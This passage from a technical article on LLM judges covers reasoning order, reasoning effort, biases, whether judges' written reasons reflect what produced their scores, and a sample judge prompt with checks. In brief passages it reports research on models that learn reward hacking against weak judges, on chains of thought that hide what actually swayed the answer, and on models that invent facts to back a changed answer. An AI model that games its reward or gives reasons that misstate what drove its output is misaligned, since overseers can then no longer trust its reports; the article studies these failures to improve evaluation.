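But the rubrics also gave away much of the answer. Each RewardBench subset had its own rubric. In the one for dangerous requests, the correct behaviour is to refuse. In the one for harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, the judge is told to expect a direct answer. A developer whose judge receives a mix of requests would have to decide which are dangerous before choosing a rubric, and that is often the hardest part of the judgment.

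The rubric's advantage also depended on model size. The rubric raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on safety from 71.6% to 84.5% but lowered the 0.6B model's from 47.8% to 44.0%. The paper reports no result for a rubric and thinking together, which is the combination most developers would want to try.

### Taking the explanation away

Feng and colleagues ran the opposite test, comparing their standard prompt, which asked for an explanation and then a verdict, with one that asked for the verdict alone. The answers in the easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, while both answers in each hard pair came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows order inconsistency in per cent for seven of the 13 judges, and lower is better.

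| Judge | Easy, explanation | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explanation | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5 | 14.2 | 39.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6 | 12.9 | 38.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

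Without the explanation, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation on hard pairs, while some of the best judges do as well or better without it.

The models follow this pattern only loosely. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 57% in relative terms, and Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite also got clearly worse, but GPT-4o-mini improved and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3, the main example of a strong model that improved, had been one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs when it explained itself. Developers can't predict the effect from a model's reputation, so they have to test the judge they plan to use.

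The experiment also measured only consistency, which a judge could improve by always favouring some superficial feature, such as length.

### Judges that reason before they write

Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 write a chain of thought before any visible text, so the verdict-only prompt didn't stop them from reasoning. This changes the conditioning argument. Let $h$ be the hidden chain. With a score-first format, the model produces its reply in three steps:

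$$h \sim p(h \mid x), \quad \text{then } s \sim p(s \mid x, h), \quad \text{then } e \sim p(e \mid x, h, s)$$

The score $s$ still comes before the visible explanation $e$, but it now comes after the hidden chain. For the clinic summary, a reply that begins with "score": 2 may follow several hundred hidden tokens comparing the summary with the notice. We therefore can no longer tell from the order of the JSON keys whether the model reasoned before deciding.

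A reasoning-first prompt may then add very little. If the hidden chain has already reached a verdict, the visible reasoning $r$ is a report on a finished decision, and

$$p(s \mid x, h, r) \approx p(s \mid x, h)$$

This would explain why Mahmud's change of order made little difference to models that already reasoned at length, and why Singh's request for evidence had no detectable effect on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures in the table above, which moved by a point or less. As with visible reasoning, the token probabilities of the score become a poor guide to the judge's uncertainty.

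The visible fields can still matter in two ways. First, the request for them is part of the prompt $x$, so it can change the hidden chain. A judge that must supply a quote for every claim may look up each quote while it thinks. This may be why DeepSeek-R1's inconsistency on easy pairs rose by 2.7 points without the explanation. That rise is far larger than the run-to-run variation Feng and colleagues measured on two other judges.

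Second, the hidden chain may be short or missing. Developers can turn reasoning off in some models, and other models adjust the amount automatically. Grayzel notes that Claude Opus 4.7 does this and doesn't accept a fixed reasoning budget. If the model skips the hidden chain because a case looks easy, the visible reasoning is all there is. So when the prompt asks for both reasons and a score, it still makes sense to put the reasons first, since this adds no tokens.

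A judge also needs a large enough reasoning budget to carry out its instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests whether judges notice omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The researchers had searched for good prompts with reasoning switched off, so a prompt could ask for a careful check that the judge had no budget to perform. When they reran one of the selected prompts, unchanged, with high reasoning effort, its score on 151 pairs rose from 0.546 to 0.669 (95% interval for the gain, 0.059 to 0.189). A team that switches reasoning on should therefore retest the prompts it rejected earlier.

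### How much reasoning effort to buy

Many current models let the developer choose how much they reason, and the best setting varies by model. In Grayzel's test on mathematical proofs, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from its default to high effort increased its reasoning from about 2,400 tokens per proof to 10,400, and the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Agreement with the human pass-or-fail decisions was 84.0% at both settings. Ten verdicts changed, with as many becoming correct as becoming wrong.

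On a different sample, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, improved from 72% at minimal reasoning effort to 84% at the highest setting. Feng and colleagues also found that its verdicts were more consistent at high effort than at low. Gemini's default setting already included a good deal of reasoning, so the two results may reflect different parts of the same relationship between reasoning effort and performance.

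*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates judges of agents that operate a computer. The judge has to identify which subgoal each step serves, whether the agent completed it and whether it was feasible. Most measures improved with more reasoning effort. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6-Sol identified the subgoals with 97.0% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for humans. On a limited budget, a smaller model at higher effort often cost less and performed better than a larger one at lower effort.

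Two results in that study go against the trend. Some models did better with no reasoning than with low effort, possibly because a small budget cuts the reasoning off before it is finished. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, generally got worse at judging feasibility with more effort, becoming too ready to call a subgoal feasible. The researchers point out that feasibility is a more subjective question, since a task that looks impossible may be doable by a method no one has found yet. Longer reasoning gives a judge more chances to think of a method, whether or not it would work.

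Low reasoning effort can do more harm when a judge's scores train another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B judges trained on a stronger judge's reasoning at low, medium or high effort. More effort produced a better judge. The researchers kept only examples on which the stronger judge's decision matched its decision at high effort, so the Qwen3-8B judges differed mainly in the reasoning they were trained on.

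They then used the low-effort and medium-effort judges to train other models. Models trained against the low-effort judge reached high scores sooner but showed more reward hacking, which means learning to raise the score without doing better work. A judge that looks adequate on a fixed test set can still fail in training, because training pushes the model toward answers the judge overrates.

### Biases that survive reasoning

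Reasoning reduces some biases but doesn't remove them. Wang, Lou and colleagues added a false statement that most people favoured the wrong answer. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across their four preference datasets.

| Judge | Type | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 21 |
| R1-70B, built on Llama 3.3 | Reasoning | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 33 |
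| Llama 3.3 70B | Non-reasoning | 37 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than others on preference data. Reasoning does seem to help modestly within each family in their results, since R1 lost less than V3 and the reasoning version of Llama lost less than the original. But GPT-4o lost the least without any long reasoning, so the choice of model mattered more. In the chains they read, the reasoning models often began with an independent assessment and then reasoned their way to the majority view.

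False appeals to authority had a similar effect on factual questions. When an invented expert endorsed a wrong option, R1 lost 11 points on average and V3 lost 22. R1 lost only three points in mathematics but 17 in history. It could check a calculation itself, whereas a confident claim about a historical fact is harder to refute by reasoning.

The DeepSeek models also favoured whichever answer came last. On one preference dataset, R1 was right 85% of the time when the better answer came second and 60% when it came first. For V3, the figures were 93% and 39%. Wang, Lou and colleagues suspected that the models treat earlier text as preliminary reasoning and later text as the conclusion. To test this, they separated the two answers with a phrase about stopping to think, and the preference for the second answer grew.

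The researchers call this superficial reflection bias. V3 has it too, so training a model to reason may not be the cause. They suggest that the cause is the DeepSeek models' shared training data. The risk is greatest when the judged answers come from reasoning models, because those answers may naturally contain such phrases.

Warning the judge about biases helps in some cases. A system prompt that described the biases and told the judge to resist them raised R1's accuracy under the false majority claim from 50% to 68% on one preference dataset, above the 63% it scored without the claim. On chemistry questions, the same prompt raised R1's accuracy by 8 points but lowered Llama's by 12.

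Reasoning also reduced position bias in Jayarao and colleagues' tests, but the bias remained large on difficult cases. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict after the two answers were swapped on 96.4% of Reasoning pairs, up from 76.4% with thinking off. On Chat Hard pairs, the rate rose only from 72.8% to 80.0%, so one verdict in five still depended on the order. Judging each pair in both orders is therefore still necessary when the judge reasons.

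### Training a judge to reason

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a judge to imitate example judgments. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead. The judge writes a chain of thought and then scores two answers from 1 to 10. It receives a reward of 2 points if its scores favour the right answer and loses 1.5 if they don't, with smaller bonuses for scores close to the correct ones. The reward also depends on the format of the chain of thought but not on its content, so training can reinforce any reasoning that leads to good scores.

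The training labels came from GPT-4, while one of the two tests, PandaLM, used human labels. These are the results on PandaLM for judges built on Qwen2.5-7B, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison. F1 here balances how well a judge recognises wins, losses and ties.

| Judge | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 64.0% | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 73.6% | 68.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.3% | 75.1 |
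| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 72.5 |

Chen, Hu and colleagues report that JudgeLRM-7B outperforms R1, a much larger model. It has a higher F1 score, but R1 is slightly ahead on agreement.

The gain over fine-tuning was also larger in subject areas where more questions required reasoning to judge, growing by about two points for every ten extra percentage points of such questions. The linear fit is close, but it is based on only five subject areas, so it is only suggestive evidence that reasoning matters most where there is something to work out.

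Adding a bonus for reasoning chains of more than 120 tokens lowered JudgeLRM's F1 from 75.1 to 71.3 and left agreement unchanged. Its chains had already grown longer during training without the bonus, presumably because the extra reasoning earned better scores.

Feng and colleagues tested these judges independently, with mixed results. On hard pairs, JudgeLRM-7B had an order inconsistency of 64.3%, compared with 81.5% for its base model. Training made the smaller JudgeLRM-3B worse, raising its inconsistency from 68.7% to 75.7%. M-Prometheus-7B, a judge fine-tuned from the same 7B model, did better than both, at 52.8%. Its training data included 480,000 judgments in many languages, so the quality and variety of the examples may matter as much as whether training rewards reasoning.

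## Whether the written reasons explain the score

Training like JudgeLRM's rewards accurate scores regardless of the reasoning that precedes them, and a prompted judge's reasons can't be assumed to explain its score either. When a developer reads why a summary got a 2, the explanation may be the real reason, or a plausible justification for a score the judge reached some other way.

Advice to "make the judge reason first" tends to conflate three claims: that the reasoning improves the score, that it caused the score, and that it is correct. The clinic summary, which deserves a 1 or a 2, shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

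Suppose the judge writes that the summary gives the wrong closing dates, and scores it 1. The dates are correct, but the summary deserves a 1 for a different reason. The written reasoning probably caused the score, but the mistake in it still matters because the same judge may give a 1 to a faithful summary with the same dates.

Now suppose the prompt contains leftover text from an earlier run, "Previous score: 2". The judge repeats the 2 and gives as its reason that the urgent line stays open. The reason is true, but the judge might have given a 4 if the leftover text had been "Previous score: 4".

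Reasoning that causes a score can also make it worse, as when the judge misreads the notice and so gives a 5. Asking for reasons can improve scores even when the reasons didn't cause them. Chiang and Lee's GPT-3.5 judge gave better scores when it had to explain them afterwards.

Human scores can test the first claim, and the notice can settle the third. The second is harder because nobody can look up what caused a score. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. (This is a different use of the word from a summary's faithfulness to its source.)

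### Planting a cue

In the best-known test of faithfulness, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. The hint might be a set of worked examples in which the right option is always the same letter. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought gives other reasons, the chain of thought has omitted something that influenced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues found models doing this in an early demonstration, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), and newer models do it too. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

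Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges. Each judge chose between two answers with invented labels, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and the researchers then swapped the labels without changing the answers. On creative writing, the swap moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices towards the "newer" text by 71 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 16, and neither judge mentioned the dates in its explanations. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of explanations, but its choices still moved by 32 points. *The Silent Judge* (2025), a smaller study that included Gemini 2.5 Flash, also found that labels changed verdicts without appearing in the explanations.

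Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice before the reason, so their results show only that explanations written after the choice leave things out. Judges that reason first might do better, but the hint tests on ordinary questions give little reason to expect this.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily false. A judge told that an expert wrote answer A might look harder for A's strengths, find some, and prefer A because of them. Its explanation would omit the expert, but the strengths it listed would still have helped produce the verdict.

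In tests of three small models on multiple-choice questions, at least 80% of the reasoning chains failed the hint test. Replacing the failing chains with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, so some of those chains had influenced the answer.

They also sampled many chains per question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would also reach about 89%, and a developer normally reads one chain, so the high figure doesn't show that the developer would see the hint mentioned. With less conspicuous hints, such as a line of metadata, extra tries made little difference.

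### Changing the reasoning

A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and have the model write only the score. For the clinic summary, a developer could take a chain that says the notice keeps the urgent line open, change "open" to "closed" and ask for the score again. If the score jumps from 2 to 5, it depends on that sentence. If it stays at 2, the result is ambiguous, because the score may have been based on something else, or the judge may have checked the edited sentence against the notice and rightly ignored it. In Chen, Hull and colleagues' experiment with swapped chains, which was a test of this kind, the chain largely determined the top answer.

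For some questions, models settle on an answer before reasoning in writing. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts a model's final answer from its internal activations before it writes any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards a different answer often changed the model's answer, and the model then sometimes invented facts to support the new answer or drew a conclusion that didn't follow from its reasoning.

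*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work which found that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. If this holds for judges, the first two claims are linked. A judge has to use its reasoning to grade a long proof, but when it can tell which of two chat replies is better without reasoning, the reasons it writes may have no effect on its verdict.

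The verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out that in a reasoning-first judge, the verdict field only transcribes a decision already made in prose. When the verdict comes first, the judge rarely changes it. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that open-weight judges opened with one answer and reasoned their way to the other on at most 5.5% of pairs. The judges may have been defending their first answer, or they may have reconsidered it and usually still agreed with it.

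Comparing the wording of two chains is a weaker test, because a single word can decide the score. For example, two clinic explanations that differ only in "open" and "closed" would be nearly identical but lead to different scores. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that chains that reached opposite answers to the same question were 96% as similar to each other as chains that reached the same answer. That similarity is therefore only weak evidence that the written reasons don't explain the answers.

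### Recovering the verdict from the reasons

In another test, a second reader sees only the explanation and says which verdict it supports. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 390 explanations from judges that compared two answers and wrote their reasons before each verdict. When the judge's verdict differed from the human label, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from 2%.

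So the wrong verdicts usually came with explanations that fitted them. But an explanation can fit either because it led to the verdict or because the judge wrote it to match. The test is also easy to pass if the explanation states the verdict. When the researchers masked such statements and had a small language model read the rest, it still recovered the judge's wrong verdict 59.0% of the time and the human verdict 22.5% of the time. Some of these "wrong" verdicts may be reasonable second opinions, since each human label came from a single annotator.

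An explanation can fit the verdict without improving it, as results from the same judges show. Asking for reasons raised average performance by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale when the judge assessed five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own call. The whole gain came from three weak judges that had often failed to give a readable verdict. The other nine lost about half a point on average.

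### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Agreement figures count a correct verdict as a success even if the judge's reasons are wrong. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second answer, partly because the first exceeded the limit and never named the product.

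The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini both chose the second answer. o3 cited the length and the missing name. o3-mini praised the second answer for its emoji and for its heading, which said the advertisements were under 100 characters, but didn't mention that the first answer was too long. It might have praised the same heading if the advertisements below it had been 150 characters long. A check for matching quotes would have passed this reason, because the heading does appear in the answer.

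The researchers had 19 models each list five reasons before giving a verdict, and another model matched these to the experts' reasons. The best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons, and o3-mini recovered little more than half as many as o3 despite similar accuracy. The models' unmatched reasons weren't necessarily false, because a judge got no credit for a valid point the expert had left out. Singh similarly checked for the criterion that decided the human choice.

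Wang, Liu and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term AI safety researchers normally use for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. The judges in the experiment need not be pretending, because a judge can learn a shortcut when training rewards only its verdicts. When the researchers also rewarded a judge for matching the human reasons, it scored 82% on JudgeBench, 7% better than a version trained only on verdicts. This suggests that better reasons can lead to better verdicts on new cases.

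A planted error is a firmer standard for checking a judge's explanation than a list of human opinions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) put a known error into one of two answers and examined the explanations that came with correct verdicts. On a hard subset, the explanation identified the relevant problem in 44% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and five other judges fell in between. The samples were very small (the interval for Gemini runs from 11% to 78%), and the model that checked the explanations sometimes rejected good ones. The results confirm that judges can be right for the wrong reason, but give little indication of how often this happens.

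### When a score is already in the prompt

The leftover line "Previous score: 2" can occur in practice, because some systems send a draft back for revision until it scores well enough and may keep the earlier score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) measured how this affects the next score.

Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The plain prompt contained the task, the text and the rubric. A second version added a note that the text was a revision, along with an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew the previous score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it revealed nothing about the text, and an independent judge would have ignored it. A third version added only the note about the revision. Each judge scored each text 100 times with each prompt at each of four temperatures, for 192,000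 calls in total.

The table shows how much the full set of added lines changed the average score. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | 95% interval | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 |
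| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | −0.02 |

With a pass mark of 4.0, the added lines lowered Claude's pass rate by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. DeepSeek-R1's score also fell, although it reasons before it replies. The experiment didn't test the earlier score without the attempt number and the word "revision", so some of the effect may come from those.

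On one summary, the researchers also told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring, and the drop grew from 0.43 points to 0.63. This is weak evidence against asking for reasoning first, because the model may still have written the score first. The required JSON still listed the score before the rationale, and the replies grew by only about 50 tokens. A warning to disregard the earlier score didn't reduce the drop either.

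Earlier labels have a similar effect. On 219 business messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong earlier label. In this case, the warning eliminated the drop.

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, September 2026) examines how a supplied score affects the written reasons. Llama and Falcon models reviewed 98 pieces of health research that specialists had already scored from 1 to 4. Including the specialists' score in the prompt made the models' scores more accurate, but the models didn't simply copy it. When the researchers supplied each of the four scores in turn, the model's own score matched the supplied one 31.9% of the time. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same score would match 25% of the time.

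The evidence in the reviews changed along with the score. When Llama-3.1-8B raised a score that had been too low, its review contained more praise and less criticism. When it lowered a score that had been too high, the review contained less about novelty. The research was the same each time, so the model had selected different evidence from it. But Preiss and Yang grouped the reviews by whether the score had moved to the specialists' level, so the comparison can't show whether the score changed the evidence or the evidence changed the score.

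The reviews also covered the specialists' criticisms much less fully than their praise. For papers that the models had first scored too low, coverage of the strengths the specialists named averaged 0.76 to 0.79, where 1 is full coverage and a partly covered point counts as half. For papers first scored too high, coverage of the weaknesses they named was 0.20 to 0.24. The 0.24 was for reviews whose scores had come down to the right level, so even those contained few of the specialists' reasons. Another language model measured the coverage, without a check against expert coding.

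The results of both studies are consistent with a judge that settles on a score early and then looks for support. When a judge uses tools, its transcript can show that the verdict contradicts the evidence it found. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) let judges inspect an AI agent's work but added a false note about an expert's verdict. In one run, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated but still failed the agent. Three language models classified the cases in which the note overturned a correct verdict. In 67% of these cases for one Claude judge and 75% for another, the judge made a correct finding and then gave a verdict that matched the note.

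Making one of these judges cite a specific observation for each requirement barely helped, as the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned only fell from 18% to 16%. Telling the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts lowered that share to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that an accurate note corrected from 30% to 12%.

Collecting the evidence before any verdict might work better. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed five small judges two summaries with false labels about who wrote them, then revealed the true labels. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. When they first had to write notes with quotes and then score from those notes alone, they changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time. But most of the experiments used two paraphrases of the same summary, and without labels the evidence-first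 judges usually called a tie, while the ordinary ones almost never did. A judge that has called a tie has little reason to change its verdict when the true labels are revealed.

### Using the reasons to dispute a score

Reasons can be useful even if they don't accurately describe what caused the score. Anyone who disagrees with the clinic summary's score of 2 can use the notice to check the statement that the urgent line stays open. If the statement is false, the score should be reviewed, whatever caused it. This works only if the reasons are specific and checkable. Even then, they can't rule out a hidden influence, such as a leftover score, because they may never mention it.

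Even when a reason is true, fixing the problem it names may not change the outcome. If the summary also had the wrong dates, fixing the urgent line would leave the score low. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tests for this in explanations of refused requests. It changes exactly the facts that the explanation names and checks whether the request then succeeds.

Three LLM judges rated 84% to 89% of these explanations as correct, giving them a 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated an explanation that passed the test above one that failed only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When asked whether the named changes would alter the outcome, one judge distinguished explanations that passed from those that failed 97% of the time. When a score is disputed, it is therefore more useful to ask whether fixing the named problem would change the score than whether the reason is correct.

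A developer can answer that question by making the edit and judging again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses such edits to test explanations of model behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. The proposed explanation was that parameters named "max" and "min" had misled it, and after the researchers renamed them, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 replies. For the clinic summary, the developer would write that the urgent line stays open and score the summary again several times. If the score rises to 5, the stated reason identified what had to change, even if the judge's written reasoning played no part in the original score.

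Whether reasons help people find wrong scores is a separate question that needs a trial with human reviewers. Some reviewers would see only the score, others would see the score with its reasons or with quotes, and all would have the original text. The trial should count both the wrong scores that reviewers correct and the right scores that they change to wrong ones. It should include persuasive explanations for wrong scores, because these can mislead reviewers. Mikhailov and colleagues' study doesn't settle whether reasons help people find wrong scores, because its readers identified which verdict an explanation supported but didn't say whether they believed it.

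## Building a judge prompt and testing each part

The prompt below combines the parts that earlier experiments tested one or two at a time. It suits a judge that doesn't reason before it replies, and a developer who wants to trace each score back to the notice.

```
You check summaries of a clinic's public notices. Rate the summary below.

Criterion: faithfulness, meaning how well the notice supports what the
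summary states. Ignore style, length and anything the summary leaves out.

Scores:
5 = the notice supports every statement in the summary.
3 = the summary adds or distorts a minor detail.
1 = the summary contradicts the notice on an important point.
Use 4 and 2 for cases in between.
If the notice is missing, cut off or unreadable, write "cannot assess"
instead of a score. If the notice is readable but doesn't mention a
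statement, treat that statement as unsupported and give a score.

Notice:
N1: The clinic is closed from 24 to 26 December.
N2: The urgent line stays open.

Summary:
S1: The clinic and its urgent line are closed from 24 to 26 December.

Reply with one JSON object. Write its keys in this order:
"evidence": one entry for each statement in the summary, with the number
   of the summary sentence, the statement, the number of the notice
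   sentence that bears on it, a short quote copied exactly from that
   sentence, and "supports", "contradicts" or "not mentioned". For
   "not mentioned", leave the notice number and the quote empty.
"reason": at most two sentences on which score description fits.
"score": 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or "cannot assess".
```

A good reply would be:

```
{"evidence": [
   {"summary": "S1", "statement": "The clinic is closed 24-26 December.",
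    "notice": "N1", "quote": "closed from 24 to 26 December",
    "relation": "supports"},
   {"summary": "S1", "statement": "The urgent line is closed.",
    "notice": "N2", "quote": "The urgent line stays open",
    "relation": "contradicts"}],
 "reason": "The dates are right, but a reader would wrongly believe that
    nobody answers the urgent line.",
 "score": 1}
```

Before anyone uses the score, a short program checks the reply:

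- The reply is valid JSON, with the evidence first and the score last. The program has to check this in the raw text, because a JSON reader ignores the order of keys.
- The score is one of the six permitted values.
- Every summary sentence has at least one entry.
- Each quote contains some text and occurs in the notice sentence named beside it, unless the entry is "not mentioned".
- The score fits the evidence. A 5 can't go with "contradicts" or "not mentioned", and a 1 needs at least one "contradicts".

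The last two checks and the rule about summary sentences don't apply when the judge replies "cannot assess". The score check catches a judge that finds the contradiction but still gives a 5, though not one that misreads the notice. *The Stability Trap* (2026) recommends using code to check everything it can verify, so a word limit for the summary would belong in this program too.

A judge's reply that fails a check needs its own category. The sample grading code in Anthropic's guide *Define success criteria and build evaluations* looks for a tag containing "correct" and counts every other reply as "incorrect". It therefore marks an answer wrong if the judge runs out of tokens while reasoning.

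### Which parts to keep

| Part | Why include it | With a reasoning model | For high-volume scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single criterion | Other qualities are less likely to affect the score | Keep | Keep |
| Score descriptions | Criteria helped GPT-4o more than reasoning did | Keep | Keep |
| Numbered sentences | A program can locate each quote | Keep if using quotes | Drop |
| Evidence quotes | A person can audit the score | Keep if someone will read them | Drop |
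| Short reason | The judge can weigh the evidence before scoring | Test without it | Drop |
| Score last | It can draw on the evidence, at no extra cost | Keep | Ask for the score alone |
| "Cannot assess" | Broken inputs don't get a made-up score | Keep | Keep |

For high-volume scoring, the developer can average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, if the API provides those probabilities. The developer can then use the full prompt on a random sample of summaries and on any whose scores someone disputes.

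A judge with a single criterion sometimes has to approve bad text. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* has separate prompts for checking whether a company's motto fits its brand and whether it is toxic. The brand prompt includes "Lift big or be a loser" as an example that passes, because the gym wanted an aggressive tone, so the toxicity prompt has to catch the insult. Likewise, a judge using the clinic prompt would give a 5 to a summary that left out the urgent line, so a second prompt should check completeness.

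Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also recommends using a separate judge for each dimension and allowing an answer such as "Unknown" when there is too little information. However, a judge can also answer "Unknown" on hard cases that contain enough information to score. The test set should therefore include a few truncated notices, and the developer should track how often the judge answers "Unknown" on complete ones.

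### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advise

All three companies advise asking for reasoning before the grade, at least with ordinary models. Anthropic recommends having the model think first and then discarding the reasoning, particularly for complex judgments. In its sample prompt, Anthropic tells the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its verdict inside another. But in another example from the same guide, which rates how well a chatbot uses the earlier conversation, Anthropic asks for only a number.

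The judge's reasoning is worth saving even when it is left out of the results. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* tells developers to read the judge's rationale when a label is wrong, then revise the prompt. The rationale may not give the real reason for the mistake, so the revised prompt still needs testing.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends reasoning before scoring because it improves performance. It also recommends pairwise comparison or pass/fail verdicts over other formats. For reasoning models, however, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* calls requests to "think step by step" or "explain your reasoning" unnecessary, and warns that step-by-step instructions can sometimes hurt performance. OpenAI now files both guides under legacy material. Its newer guide for GPT-5.5 recommends describing the outcome, success criteria, evidence rules and output format, and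 avoiding prescribed steps unless the exact path matters. The clinic prompt mostly fits this advice, since it specifies what evidence to return but not how the judge should reason.

Google takes a middle position. It claims that writing the rationale first can "drastically improve the accuracy", but considers this less critical, though still good practice, when the model's thinking level is high. In Google's sample code, the schema lists the label before the rationale, and a separate setting reverses them. A developer who copied the schema without that setting might get a judge that scores before it explains.

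OpenAI's scoring tool asks for the score first and then the reasoning steps, according to OpenAI's documentation. The example there sets a reasoning effort, so the model may have reasoned before writing either field. OpenAI is now phasing the tool out.

None of these guides cites an experiment to support its advice on order. OpenAI's guidance includes a result from the evaluation company Braintrust, which reports that one customer's judge went from an F1 of 0.12 with GPT-4o to 0.74 with o1. That result compares two models, and no sample size is given.

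Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, tested hidden reasoning by having judges score 2,904 records of AI coding sessions with planted failures. A high thinking setting substantially improved small and mid-sized judges but made almost no difference to the strongest ones. Apollo suggests this may be because its output format already required a long structured rationale. If so, visible and hidden reasoning can substitute for each other, and a developer should test each thinking setting with and without the "reason" field.

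### Setting up the test

People first label a set of summaries as acceptable or not. Google's *Build an expert judge* recommends revising the rubric until expert labellers reach a kappa of at least 0.61 with each other, then using the majority label if there are three or more labellers. The developer splits the labelled summaries into a development set, for revising the prompt, and a held-out set that nobody looks at until the prompt is final. All summaries of the same notice should go in the same set, or the prompt could be tuned to notices that also appear in the held-out set.

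Google suggests 30 to 50 examples for development, a target such as 85% agreement, and a "final exam" of 20 new examples. Twenty examples are enough to expose a badly broken judge but far too few to compare two decent prompts, because a judge that gets 17 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 62% to 97%.

Google also recommends a bootstrap test, which draws 30 examples at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates agreement at least ten times. If agreement varies a lot, Google treats the judge as unreliable. But for any judge with 85% agreement, the figure will vary by about 6.5 points between draws because 30 is a small sample, so the test reflects the size of the dataset more than the quality of the judge.

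The mix of labels also matters. Google's example set has 20 failures and 10 passes, to give the developer more chances to improve detection. Suppose a judge catches 18 of the 20 bad summaries and accepts 8 of the 10 good ones, for 87% agreement. If only 50 of every 1,000 summaries in real use are bad, the same judge will flag 45 of them along with 190 good ones, so fewer than one in five flagged summaries will be bad. The held-out set should therefore have a mix of labels similar to real use, or the developer should calculate results for good and bad summaries separately and reweight them.

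The developer then compares four versions of the prompt:

| Version | Output, in order | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Score | |
| Score-first | Score, reason | Asks for a reason |
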